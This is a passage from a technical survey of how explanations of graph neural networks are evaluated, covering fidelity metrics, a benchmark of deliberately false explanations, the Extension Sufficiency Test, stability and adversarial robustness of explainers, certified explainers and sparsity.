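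Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either kind of removal is correct. Deletion can produce chemically impossible molecules, and suppression can produce internal calculations that never occurred in training, so both can take the GNN out of distribution. All nine datasets are for graph classification, and all three GATv2 cells involve molecules, so the results may not extend to other tasks. The team changed the set of datasets and the main output measure after discarding an earlier run, which makes the study less rigorous than one with a fixed plan.

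They recommend that papers report four things with every fidelity score: the kind of removal, the output measure, the class whose score they track, and whether they remove edges in one direction or both. The question being asked sometimes determines the kind of removal. A chemist who wants to know what would happen without a bond needs structural deletion, while an engineer who wants to know which messages a GNN relied on in the unchanged graph needs suppression. If the question does not determine the kind of removal, Di Mauro and colleagues advise testing with both.

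## Testing the metrics on explanations known to be wrong

A good score from a faithfulness metric is informative only if a false explanation would have scored badly. Researchers had rarely checked this directly. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin and colleagues point out that earlier work either checked whether the metric favours the ground truth, which assumes that the GNN uses the ground truth, or damaged an explanation step by step with random edits and checked whether its score steadily worsened. Zheng and colleagues used the second method for robust fidelity.

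Passing the second test shows that a metric can rank explanations, but its scores could still all be too high or too low. Random damage is also only one way for an explanation to be wrong. The extractor in a self-explainable GNN is trained, so it might pick the same irrelevant node every time, and a metric that penalises noise could easily miss that error.

### An accurate model with an empty explanation

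Azzolin and colleagues created a dataset called RBGV to study this kind of error. Each of its 5,000 graphs has up to 100 red and blue nodes with random links between them, plus one green and one violet node with no links. A graph's label is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. Since the green and violet nodes are in every graph, they don't help predict the label.

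Consider a self-explainable GNN with the following extractor e and classifier g:

$$e(G)=\begin{cases}\text{green node} & \text{if red}\ge\text{blue}\\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue}>\text{red}\end{cases}\qquad g(R)=\begin{cases}\text{negative} & \text{if } R \text{ is green}\\ \text{positive} & \text{if } R \text{ is violet}\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This model is always right. The extractor sees the entire graph, so it can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes and encode the result in its choice of node, which the classifier only has to decode.

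Even so, the explanation is degenerate, meaning that it encodes the predicted label but doesn't show how the model reached it. It suggests that a violet node makes a graph positive, but a model that really relied on the green and violet nodes could do no better than chance. The comparison that determines the label happens inside the extractor and doesn't appear in the explanation. We could even swap the colours in both parts of the model, so that violet stood for negative and green for positive, without losing accuracy.

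Ordinary training does not rule out such models. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can reach the lowest possible expected loss with degenerate explanations, in most cases helped by a training objective that favours small explanations. The proof assumes that the extractor gives only extreme scores and never returns an empty explanation. It does not show that training will find these models.

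### The rejection ratio

The benchmark covers four datasets and three architectures (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN). Azzolin and colleagues trained the models to give irrelevant explanations while still predicting accurately.

| Dataset | Task | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RBGV | decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones | the green or violet node |
| MNISTsp | recognise a handwritten digit from a graph of image patches | background patches |
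| MUTAG (4,337 molecules) | predict mutagenicity | hydrogen or carbon atoms |
| SST2P | judge whether a short text is positive or negative | a comma or full stop added to every text |

In 11 of the 12 combinations, the explanations closely matched the intended false ones, with F1 scores above 92%. The exception was SMGNN on SST2P, at 59%. MUTAG is the dataset where it is least clear that the intended explanations are false, because carbon atoms form the frame of an organic molecule and a model may well use some of them. But an explanation that marks only carbon atoms still omits groups such as NO₂.

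To compare metrics with different scales, Azzolin and colleagues imagine an auditor who must accept or reject each explanation. For N graphs and a metric that measures sufficiency, the rejection ratio is

$$\text{RejRatio}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{G'\in\mathcal{I}(G_i)}\mathbb{1}\left[f(G')\neq f(G_i)\right]$$

where $f$ gives the predicted class and $\mathcal{I}(G_i)$ is the set of changed graphs that the metric allows. The maximum is 1 if any of these changes alters the prediction, so a single such change is enough to reject the explanation. For necessity metrics the condition is reversed, and the auditor rejects an explanation if some change to it leaves the prediction the same. Metrics that sample their changes get 50 attempts per graph. A change also counts as altering the prediction if it leaves the model nearly undecided, for example with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 when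 there are two classes.

Every explanation in the benchmark is meant to be false, so the ideal ratio is 100%. The table gives the percentage range across the three architectures. Suf here replaces the explanation's complement with that of another graph with the same label. Nec deletes random edges from the explanation. Counterfactual fidelity perturbs the importance scores instead of the graph. EST is the new test that Azzolin and colleagues propose.

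| Metric | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Robust Fid- | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fid+ | no edges to delete | 61–75 | 61–65 | no edges to delete |
| Nec | no edges to delete | 44–55 | 53–57 | no edges to delete |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
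| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Each of the older metrics misses many false explanations on at least one dataset. An auditor using Suf would reject 99% of the false explanations on MUTAG but accept at least 97% of those on RBGV, so good performance on one dataset does not guarantee it on another. An auditor using Fid+ would accept about 95% of the false explanations on MUTAG.

### Why the older metrics miss the green node

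A small graph with three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet illustrates the problem. The model above predicts "negative" for this graph and outputs the green node as the explanation.

| Metric | Change to the graph | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | keep only the green node | no red or blue nodes, a tie, so still negative | accept |
| Robust Fid- | delete links outside the explanation | still three red and two blue, so negative | accept |
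| Suf | replace everything except the green node with the rest of another negative graph | still no blue majority, so negative | accept |
| Fid+ | delete the green node | the classifier does not get its signal and is undecided | accept |

Fid- would do better on positive graphs, where a violet node alone also produces a tie and so changes the prediction to negative. If the classes were balanced, Fid- would therefore reject about half of this model's explanations. The trained models' lower ratios suggest that they do not follow the formula exactly when given a single node.

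Necessity metrics fail for a more basic reason. The classifier reads the answer from the green node, so deleting the node changes the output, even if the node had little to do with the extractor's choice. Combining sufficiency and necessity doesn't help, since the green node passes both Fid- and Fid+.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) considers every graph between the explanation and the full input:

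$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $d$ measures how much it changes. Lower values are better, and 0 means that no deletion outside the explanation changes the output. Taking the maximum prevents many deletions with little effect from masking one that shows the explanation is wrong.

The algorithm keeps the explanation and includes each other node with a probability of one half, then does the same for the remaining edges outside the explanation. It runs the whole model on the result and repeats this up to a fixed budget. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) defines a similar sufficiency score, based on sampling subgraphs that contain the explanation and checking whether the predicted class stays the same.

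In the small graph, EST might keep the green node, one red node and both blue nodes. Blue now has a majority, so the prediction becomes positive and the auditor rejects the explanation. Of the 32 ways to select from the five red and blue nodes, six give a blue majority, so a single draw has a 19% chance of producing one, and 50 draws are almost certain to. EST succeeds because it can delete some of the red and blue nodes while keeping others, which changes the quantity the model actually uses.

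A metric could also score well in this benchmark by rejecting every explanation. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues trained models on RBGV and MNISTsp to return explanations that contain everything needed for the prediction. In the small graph, that explanation would be the three red nodes, because deleting blue nodes can't produce a blue majority. EST rejected about 1% of these explanations on RBGV and 1–7% on MNISTsp, while Suf rejected 76–93% on RBGV and 35–86% on MNISTsp. A swap in RBGV can combine the three red nodes with 40 blue ones from a larger negative graph, so a sufficient explanation can fail Suf's test. Because Suf also rejects many sufficient explanations, its 99% on MNISTsp is weaker evidence that it can identify wrong ones.

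The check did not include MUTAG, where nobody knows exactly which features a model could use. EST rejects at least 94% of the false explanations there, but it may reject some of them because the molecules are broken.

### What EST costs

Azzolin and colleagues accept that EST may reject faithful explanations, because its random deletions can create out-of-distribution graphs. They prefer this error to accepting a false explanation. The earlier example of the 20-edge house graph suggests that this error could be common. In that example, the GNN needs the complete motif and at least 10 edges to predict "house". If EST deletes only edges, fewer than 10 remain in 2.9% of draws, so a test with 50 draws would wrongly reject the motif 77% of the time. Deleting nodes as well would make this more likely.

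A limited budget causes the opposite error. In principle, a full search would reject the green node in any negative RBGV graph with at least one blue node, by keeping that blue node and deleting all the red ones. But in a graph with 60 red and 20 blue nodes, only about one random draw in 730,000 has a blue majority. This may be why EST's ratio on RBGV is only 48–49% with 50 draws. For GSAT, a larger budget raised EST's ratio to about 65%, while the other metrics' ratios rose little or not at all.

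EST also cannot detect irrelevant edges in an explanation, though it is useful for finding out whether the explanation leaves something out. Adding irrelevant edges leaves less to delete, and an explanation consisting of the whole graph always passes, as it does with Fid-.

For some predictions, even an empty explanation passes a deletion test. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler et al., 2026) proves that deletion tests check nothing when deletions cannot change a graph's class. For example, deletions cannot create a cycle in a graph that has none, so any single node counts as a sufficient explanation for "this graph has no cycles". In the running example, the GNN predicts "ring" whenever the house motif is incomplete. Deleting edges never completes a house, so EST would accept every explanation of a ring prediction, including a degenerate one. RBGV does not expose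 this weakness because deletions can reverse either majority in nearly every graph.

A stricter test could require the prediction to hold for every graph that contains the explanation. Weinbauer and colleagues show that this requirement often cannot be met. In nine of the ten datasets they examined, some graphs are contained in a larger graph with a different label. Any part of the smaller graph is also part of the larger one, so no explanation of the smaller graph can guarantee its label, even if the explanation is the whole graph. This affects 14% of the molecules in the small version of MUTAG, but only 0.3% in the larger version that the benchmark uses.

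### Self-explainable GNNs without imposed explanations

Evidence that self-explainable GNNs can be unfaithful is older than the benchmark. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN on four datasets. They compared each model's explanations with random subgraphs of the same size to check whether a good score was better than chance. ProtGNN had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00 on MUTAG, but so did the random subgraphs. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain, random subgraphs beat GISST's explanations on unfaithfulness, Fid- and Fid+, while both versions of PIGNN beat random subgraphs on all three.

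These results were a warning, but they could not show whether the explanations or the metrics were bad, because nobody knew which explanations were false. Azzolin and colleagues returned to the question with EST. They trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their usual objectives, chose settings that favour small explanations, and analysed the ten combinations that learned their task. Ratios and accuracies are percentages averaged over training runs. The descriptions come from example explanations, often from a single run.

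| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | EST | Fid- | Robust Fid- | What the examples highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100 | 59 | 12 | 6 | one red or one blue node |
| RBGV | DIR | 98 | 70 | 28 | 30 | violet for negative, one blue node for positive |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 99 | 87 | 54 | 78 | green and violet for negative, nothing for positive |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 95 | 2 | 1 | 5 | the digit and some background |
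| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 87 | 100 | 69 | 96 | background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 81 | 65 | 51 | 37 | atoms that say little about the label |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 78 | 75 | 62 | 50 | atoms that say little about the label |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the whole text |
| SST2P | DIR | 83 | 50 | 38 | 14 | punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83 | 4 | 2 | 4 | emotional words |

The clearest degenerate explanations come from DIR and SMGNN on RBGV, SMGNN on MNISTsp and DIR on SST2P. Nobody trained these models to hide anything, but they highlight much the same irrelevant parts of the graph as the models in the benchmark. GSAT's explanations on RBGV are a milder failure. They highlight a single red node, which is relevant to the task but does not show that the model has to compare all the red and blue nodes.

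Azzolin and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell by inspection whether the explanations on MUTAG are faithful. The high rejection ratios are consistent with degenerate explanations, but EST's sensitivity to unusual fragments could also contribute.

The same designs can also produce reasonable explanations, as GSAT did on MNISTsp and SMGNN did on SST2P. SMGNN highlighted informative words in SST2P but background in another dataset, so the architecture alone does not determine whether an explanation is faithful. GSAT's ratio of 0% on SST2P is not a success, because GSAT marked every word and left EST nothing to delete.

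Averages over several runs can also hide complete failures. In one run of SMGNN on RBGV, Fid- rejected none of the explanations of negative graphs, although these explanations showed only green and violet nodes. EST rejected 99% of them.

Another way to check a self-explainable GNN is to feed its explanation back into it and see whether it returns the same explanation. Earlier research had found that it often does not. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that removing or weakening edges changes the messages that reach the remaining nodes, which changes the scores of some edges. On BA-2Motifs, the motif edges mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some other edges changed. Tai and colleagues therefore reduce the score of any edge that is unstable between the two passes. This improved the explanations in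 their experiments and increased computing time by about 4–6%.

Stability of this kind does not prove that an explanation is faithful. If we feed the green node back into the model from the RBGV example, the extractor finds no red or blue nodes, treats this as a tie and selects the green node again. The explanation is perfectly consistent even though it contains none of the red or blue nodes that the extractor compares.

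## Robustness: when an explanation should stay the same

Inconsistent explanations are hard to use, though consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. A chemist who runs an explainer twice on the same molecule and gets two different sets of atoms has little reason to act on either.

Papers use the words "robustness" and "stability" for four different properties:

| What changes | What should stay the same | Typical measure |
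|---|---|---|
| the graph, slightly | the explanation | distance between the two masks |
| the random seed, the restart or the trained GNN | the explanation | number of edges on which the runs differ |
| the graph, in a way chosen to mislead | the explanation | share of the explanation's edges that change |
| the graph, through noise | a counterfactual's power to flip the prediction | share of noisy graphs where it still does |

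Robust fidelity is a corrected version of a correctness score, so it measures none of these. "Stability" can also mean that an explainer's fidelity stays steady as its explanations grow, but a perfect explainer can fail that test. In the running example, an explainer that ranks the six motif edges first has a Fid- of 0.7 when it returns five edges and 0 when it returns six.

### Small changes to the graph

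GraphXAI's stability score is the largest distance between the explanation of a graph G and the explanations of slightly changed graphs G':

$$\text{Instability}(G)=\max_{G'\in\beta(G)} D\big(M_G,\,M_{G'}\big)\qquad D(M,M')=1-\frac{M\cdot M'}{\lVert M\rVert\,\lVert M'\rVert}$$

$M_G$ is the mask for G, D is the cosine distance, and lower values are better. The set β(G) contains only changes that keep the predicted label the same and move the GNN's outputs or internal numbers by at most a small amount δ. Without these limits, the score would penalise explainers for responding to real changes in the prediction.

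In the running example, deleting one of the 14 edges outside the motif leaves the probability of "house" at 0.9, so the change is allowed. Deleting a motif edge does not count, because it lowers the probability to 0.2. Suppose the explainer returns the six motif edges before an allowed deletion, and five of them plus one outside edge afterwards. The masks share five edges, so the distance is 1 − 5/6 ≈ 0.17. If another allowed deletion left only three of the six motif edges in the explanation, the distance would be 0.5, and that would be the score.

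However, the reasons for a prediction can change even when the output doesn't. In the graph with two houses, the GNN outputs 0.9 if at least one house is complete, and an explainer might mark the first house. Deleting an edge from that house leaves the output at 0.9, but the prediction now depends entirely on the second house. If the explainer correctly switches to the second house, it gets a distance of 1, the worst possible. Comparing the GNN's internal numbers before and after the deletion could exclude this case, but a strict limit on how much they may differ would also exclude many harmless changes.

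An explainer that ignores the graph and always returns the same six edges has an instability of 0. It gives the same answer for every seed, and no attacker can mislead it, but its explanations are worthless. A stability score is therefore useful only alongside a correctness score.

In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) tested seven explainers and two random baselines on nine real-world datasets. For node classification, they changed each node's features slightly, rewired a few of its edges, or did both, and compared the explanations before and after. Each explanation kept the top 25% of edges or features. They measured the difference between them by normalised L1 distance, which for hard masks is the share of entries that differ. The table shows the average instability for a credit-default graph and a citation network.

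| Method | Credit defaulter | Ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.378 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.381 |
| Plain gradients | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| GraphLIME | 0.225 | 0.374 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.156 | 0.270 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.140 | 0.372 |
| GraphMASK | 0.036 | 0.125 |

Two independent random selections of 25% of the entries differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them, which is the level expected by chance. GNNExplainer's scores are almost exactly at this level on both datasets, so its explanations before and after the change had no more in common than two random selections. On the citation network, five of the seven explainers are at or close to chance.

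GraphMASK, which learns to identify unnecessary messages in a GNN, is the most stable method on both datasets. But on the citation network it has the highest unfaithfulness of the nine methods, at 0.586 compared with 0.431 for random edges.

The cause of GNNExplainer's result is unclear. The method starts each optimisation from a random mask, so two runs can differ even if the graph does not change. A stability test for such a method needs a control in which the explainer runs twice on the unchanged graph. Only disagreement beyond the level found in the control is a response to the change in the graph.

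Some instability may also come from the GNN. For plain gradients, Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound of the form

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\gamma\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

where x and x' are the original and changed features and γ grows with the GNN's weights. A GNN with large weights can therefore have gradients that change sharply between similar inputs, and a faithful gradient explanation will change with them. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large γ permits instability but does not prove it.

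Rankings of explainers by stability also vary between studies. The GraphXAI team found PGExplainer the most stable method on its generated graphs, with 35% less instability than the average of the others, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found its stability near chance. The studies used different distances and different graphs, so these results don't show that PGExplainer is stable in general.

### Running the explainer again

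An explainer that starts from random numbers can produce different explanations of the same graph on different runs. Zhao et al. give an example from sentiment analysis, in which each word of a sentence is a node. The sentence, labeled positive, says that a film will not win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts. In one run, GNNExplainer marked "definitely win some hearts". In another, it marked "win academy awards", the opposite of what the sentence says about the awards.

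To measure this disagreement, Zhao et al. ran each explainer five times and compared the k highest-ranked edges. With R runs and top-k edge sets $E_1,\dots,E_R$, the average structural Hamming distance is

$$\text{SHD}_k=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\left|E_a\,\triangle\,E_b\right|$$

where $E_a\triangle E_b$ contains the edges that are in one set but not the other. The distance is 0 if all runs agree and 2k if no two runs share an edge.

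| Dataset | Explainer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Grid | GNNExplainer | 0.86 | 1.85 | 3.14 | 4.39 |
| Tree-Grid | GNNExplainer with alignment | 0.68 | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Tree-Grid | PGExplainer | 0.74 | 1.23 | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| Tree-Grid | PGExplainer with alignment | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| MUTAG | GNNExplainer | 1.12 | 1.74 | 3.40 | 4.78 |
| MUTAG | GNNExplainer with alignment | 1.03 | 1.51 | 3.02 | 3.85 |
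| MUTAG | PGExplainer | 0.91 | 1.53 | 2.57 | 3.42 |
| MUTAG | PGExplainer with alignment | 0.59 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 1.15 |

A distance of 4.78 with k = 6 means that two runs of GNNExplainer on a molecule typically differ in about 2.4 of the six edges. With k = 1, the distance of 1.12 means that the runs rank different edges first 56% of the time. The distance also depends on the choice of k. On Tree-Grid, PGExplainer's distance is 1.23 for two edges but only 0.46 for four, so the runs mostly select the same four edges but rank them differently.

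Zhao et al. attribute the disagreement to the explainers' objective. Many subgraphs can produce the same label, so an explainer optimized only to preserve the label may return any of them. They therefore added an alignment penalty, which grows as the GNN's internal representation of the subgraph moves away from that of the full graph. The penalty reduced disagreement in every row of the table. It also improved agreement with the ground truth, raising PGExplainer's ROC-AUC on MUTAG from 83.7% to 95.9%, so the explainer was not just returning the same arbitrary subgraph each time.

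Longer optimisation may not make GNNExplainer's rankings more stable. Di Mauro and colleagues ran it five times per graph for 100 epochs (optimisation steps), and the rankings were often only weakly correlated. In a separate pilot, they tried budgets of up to 1,600 epochs but could not confirm that the rankings had settled at any of them. A published GNNExplainer picture from a single run may therefore be one of several quite different pictures that the same settings could produce.

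An explainer can return different explanations on different runs without having failed. In the graph with two houses, an explainer might mark either house at random. The top-6 distance between two runs is then 0 if they mark the same house and 12 if they don't, which averages to 6. This is worse than GNNExplainer's distance on MUTAG, yet every run returns a complete and sufficient explanation. We can distinguish this case from a real failure by testing each run's explanation for sufficiency. If they all pass, the graph probably contains redundant evidence, and the most informative output would be a list of the alternatives.

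Retraining the GNN can also change its explanations, because two GNNs with the same accuracy may use different rules. The Explanation Ensemble method trains several GNNs and treats edges on which their explanations disagree as unreliable. According to Tai and colleagues, using five models adds about 400% to the computation. The method is useful for learning about the data, such as which chemical groups cause mutations, but less so for auditing one particular GNN, since an edge that only this GNN uses still belongs in its explanation.

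### Feeding the explanation back in

Self-inconsistency, which occurs when a self-explainable GNN changes its explanation on a second pass, is a special case of sensitivity to changes in the graph. Tai and colleagues measure it as

$$\text{ESC}=d\big(M^{(1)},M^{(2)}\big)$$

where $M^{(1)}$ is the mask for the original graph, $M^{(2)}$ is the mask for the graph weighted by $M^{(1)}$, and d is, for example, the mean absolute difference between the edge scores.

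Their correction for unstable edges uses the same difference, edge by edge. An edge whose score is $m^{(1)}$ in the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ in the second gets the new score

$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.8 and then 0.3, while a motif edge scores 0.7 and then 0.65. The first pass ranks the irrelevant edge higher. With η = 1, its score falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the motif edge's score falls to 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.67, which puts them in the right order.

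The correction relies on Tai and colleagues' hypothesis that the GNN learns to give certain edges a high or low score regardless of their surroundings, while the scores of the other edges depend mostly on their neighbourhood. They tested this on BA-2Motifs by increasing the penalty on large explanations. Under a weak penalty, the scores of motif edges barely changed when the scores of neighbouring edges did, and accuracy was around 95–97%. Under the strongest penalty, motif edges became at least as sensitive to their surroundings as the other edges, and accuracy fell to 81%. In this test, motif edges were therefore stable only when the penalty was weak enough for the model to score them highly.

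With GIN as the underlying GNN, the correction raised the ROC-AUC against the ground truth in all 16 combinations of four self-explainable designs and four datasets. The largest gain was from 83.5% to 87.4%. Faithfulness results were mixed. On Mutagenicity, for example, Fid- for a GNN called GAT worsened from 0.37% to 1.22%. Tai and colleagues think this may be because the corrected graphs are out of distribution. Another possibility is that the model used some of the unstable edges.

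### Changes chosen to mislead

Tests that use random changes can miss the few changes that alter an explanation most. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, showed that an adversary can slightly change a graph so that the GNN's prediction stays correct but the explanation changes drastically. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) found that changes optimised against PGExplainer also altered the explanations of Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer and SubgraphX. The weakness therefore affects more than one explainer, although some of the difference for GNNExplainer could come from its random starts.

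A year later, much the same team tested a new defence called XGNNCert. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) let an attacker change two edges outside the explanation and measured the share of the explanation's edges that changed. They compared XGNNCert with V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee.

| Dataset | V-InfoR | XGNNCert |
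|---|---|---|
| Graphs with houses | 48.4% | 7.4% |
| Graphs with diamonds | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| Graphs with wheels | 65.4% | 4.2% |
| Benzene | 83.8% | 1.4% |
| Fluoride–carbonyl | 63.2% | 1.4% |

V-InfoR's explanations changed by about half or more on every dataset, even though it was designed to withstand corrupted graphs. However, two edges can be a sizeable part of a graph. The graphs with houses have 15.6 edges on average, so the attacker changed about 13% of their edges.

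### Certified explainers

An explainer that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one, so Li and colleagues define robustness as a guarantee against every possible attack of a given size. An explainer that returns k edges is $(M_\lambda,\lambda)$-certifiably robust on a graph if, after any change to at most $M_\lambda$ edges, the prediction stays the same and at least λ of the k edges remain in the explanation. For hard masks of equal size, this limits the cosine distance to at most 1 − λ/k. GraphXAI's score, in contrast, is an estimate of the largest distance, based only on the changes tested.

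XGNNCert gets its guarantee by splitting the evidence and taking votes:

1. A hash function assigns every possible edge, whether or not it is in the graph, to one of T groups.
2. Each group yields one subgraph, made of the real edges in that group plus every possible edge from about 30% of the other groups.
3. The GNN classifies each subgraph, and the most common label becomes the prediction.
4. An existing explainer scores the edges of each subgraph that received this label. An edge gets one vote from every subgraph where it is in the top 30%.
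5. The k edges of the original graph with the most votes form the explanation.

The added edges in step 2 are the same for every graph with the same nodes, so an attacker cannot influence them. Changing one real edge therefore affects only one subgraph, and changing M edges affects at most M. Ignoring ties, the guarantee holds for every M that satisfies both

$$n_y-n_b>2M\qquad\text{and}\qquad n_l-n_h>2M$$

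Here $n_y$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of votes for the winning label and the runner-up. $n_l$ is the number of votes for the explanation's λ-th strongest edge, and $n_h$ is the number for the (k − λ + 1)-th strongest edge outside the explanation, including edges the attacker could add.

For example, suppose that T = 70, and 60 subgraphs vote "house" and 10 vote "ring". Each changed edge can move one vote from "house" to "ring", which reduces the lead of 50 by two, so "house" still wins after 24 changes. Suppose also that the explanation has six edges and we want at least four of them to survive. At most two edges from outside the explanation may then overtake its fourth-strongest edge, so we compare that edge with the third-strongest outside edge. If they have 40 and 29 votes, the lead of 11 lasts through five changes. The guarantee covers the smaller of the two numbers of changes, so at least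 four edges survive any five changes.

On the graphs with houses, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the motif's edges would stay in the explanation after an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes, which is a large attack on graphs averaging 15.6 edges. Keeping two edges is a modest guarantee, since two random selections of six edges from such a graph would share 2.3 on average. But it is stronger than that comparison suggests, because it holds in the worst case.

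The voting also has drawbacks. The explainer has to run T times, although it can process the subgraphs in parallel. Li and colleagues say that XGNNCert maintains the accuracy of the original explanations. This is roughly true for houses, where PGExplainer's accuracy fell from 0.740 to 0.725 with the default settings. On molecules the loss was larger, from 0.552 to 0.468 for benzene and from 0.531 to 0.373 for fluoride–carbonyl. The result can also depend on how the nodes are numbered, because the hash function uses the node numbers. An explanation should not be sensitive to renumbering, which does not change the graph. Li and colleagues report that overall performance is fairly stable under renumbering, but the explanations of individual graphs may still change.

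A more serious problem is that the certified edges may not explain the prediction. XGNNCert explains the vote, not a single run of the original GNN, and the vote may barely depend on edges. When Li and colleagues left out the added edges, each subgraph contained only the real edges of one group. Dividing 15.6 edges among 70 groups leaves about 80% of the subgraphs with no edges, yet the vote still classified 90.0% of the house dataset correctly, compared with 92.0% for the original GNN. The node features probably provide most of the information needed for classification. Such a vote would be robust to changed edges because it barely depends on them, and the certificate does not show whether the vote used the edges in the explanation.

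### Counterfactuals under noise

A counterfactual explanation, such as deleting a set of edges S, is robust if it still flips the prediction when the graph is slightly noisy. One way to score this is

$$\text{Hold}(S)=\Pr\big[f(G'\setminus S)\neq f(G')\ \big|\ f(G')=f(G)\big]$$

where f gives the predicted class and G' is a randomly perturbed copy of G. The condition excludes copies in which the noise alone has already changed the prediction. In the running example, deleting C flips the prediction however many outside edges the noise removes, so its score under that kind of noise is 1.

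The toy classifier for the four-node graph, with its threshold of 27, shows how a counterfactual can fail. Suppose that noise raises node b's feature from 1 to 1.2:

| Graph | Total without noise | Total with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 38 (positive) | 40 (positive) |
| Without a–c | 26 (negative) | 27.6 (positive) |
| Without a–c and b–c | 16 (negative) | 16.8 (negative) |

The noise does not change the original prediction, but deleting a–c no longer flips it. Deleting b–c as well flips it by a wide margin. The smallest counterfactual is often fragile in this way, because a method that looks for the smallest sufficient change tends to stop just across the decision boundary.

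Bajaj and co-authors proposed a method for finding robust counterfactuals on GNNs in 2021. Li and colleagues say that both this method and V-InfoR are ineffective against stronger attacks, but the results they cite include figures only for V-InfoR. Resisting an attacker is also a stricter requirement than resisting noise, so a counterfactual that fails against an attacker may still be reliable when the only threat is measurement error.

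## Compactness: how small an explanation should be

An explanation can be faithful and stable but too large to use. B, the whole graph in the running example, preserves the prediction and never changes between runs, but someone reading it still has to interpret all 20 edges. Researchers therefore also measure compactness, usually as sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, an experimental survey, write it as

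$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{m}{M}$$

where m is the number of edges in the explanation and M the number in the graph. A, the motif, has a sparsity of 1 − 6/20 = 0.70. B has a sparsity of 0, and C, the single motif edge, has 0.95.

Sparsity separates A from B, which the fidelity scores could not do, but it ranks C above both. An explanation that marks nothing gets a perfect score of 1, so high sparsity is a merit only if the explanation has also passed a test of correctness.

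### What to count

The formula works for any unit, and the choice of unit can change the result a great deal. *FlowX*, an explainer by Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), scores message flows, which are the routes that messages take through the layers of a GNN. In the four-node graph from the first section, with its two layers, one such flow runs from d through c to a. Suppose an explanation consists of that flow alone:

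| Unit | In the explanation | In the graph | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Edges | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Directed edges | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Layer edges | 2 | 24 | 0.92 |
| Message flows | 1 | 38 | 0.97 |

A layer edge is a directed edge in one particular layer. Each layer here has 12, including an edge from each node to itself, because every node also passes its number to itself. The number of flows, 38, equals the graph's total after two layers because every node started with 1 and each flow adds 1 to the total.

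Gui and colleagues use a traffic jam at a crossroads to argue for flows, the smallest unit of explanation. An explanation made of edges can show which roads carry traffic into and out of the crossroads, but not which way the cars from a given road turn. A planner who wants to build an overpass needs the complete routes, which flows show. A few flows can therefore be more informative than the edges they run along, although both look the same on a map.

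Compactness should be measured separately for edges and node features. If an explanation keeps 6 of 20 edges and 900 of 1,000 features, its sparsity is 0.70 for edges and 0.10 for features. Pooling the two gives 1 − 906/1020 = 0.11, which almost entirely reflects the features. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives each its own compactness score, where lower is better. In its node classification tests, Deconv scored 39.6 on edges, close to the best of the eight explainers at 37.0. On features it scored 67.9, the second-worst result, against a best of 25.1.

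The denominator matters most in node classification, where the input may be one very large network. Suppose a network has 10,000 edges, and 20 of them are close enough to the target node to affect its label. An explanation with six edges has a sparsity of 0.9994 relative to the network and 0.70 relative to the neighbourhood. An explainer that returned the entire neighbourhood would still score 0.998 relative to the network, but 0 relative to the neighbourhood. Funke and colleagues use the neighbourhood, which is the better choice because edges outside it cannot be part of the explanation.

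### Measuring a soft mask

Counting edges with nonzero scores does not measure compactness for soft masks. GNNExplainer's scores come from a sigmoid function, which never outputs exactly 0, so every edge counts as part of the explanation and the sparsity is always 0.

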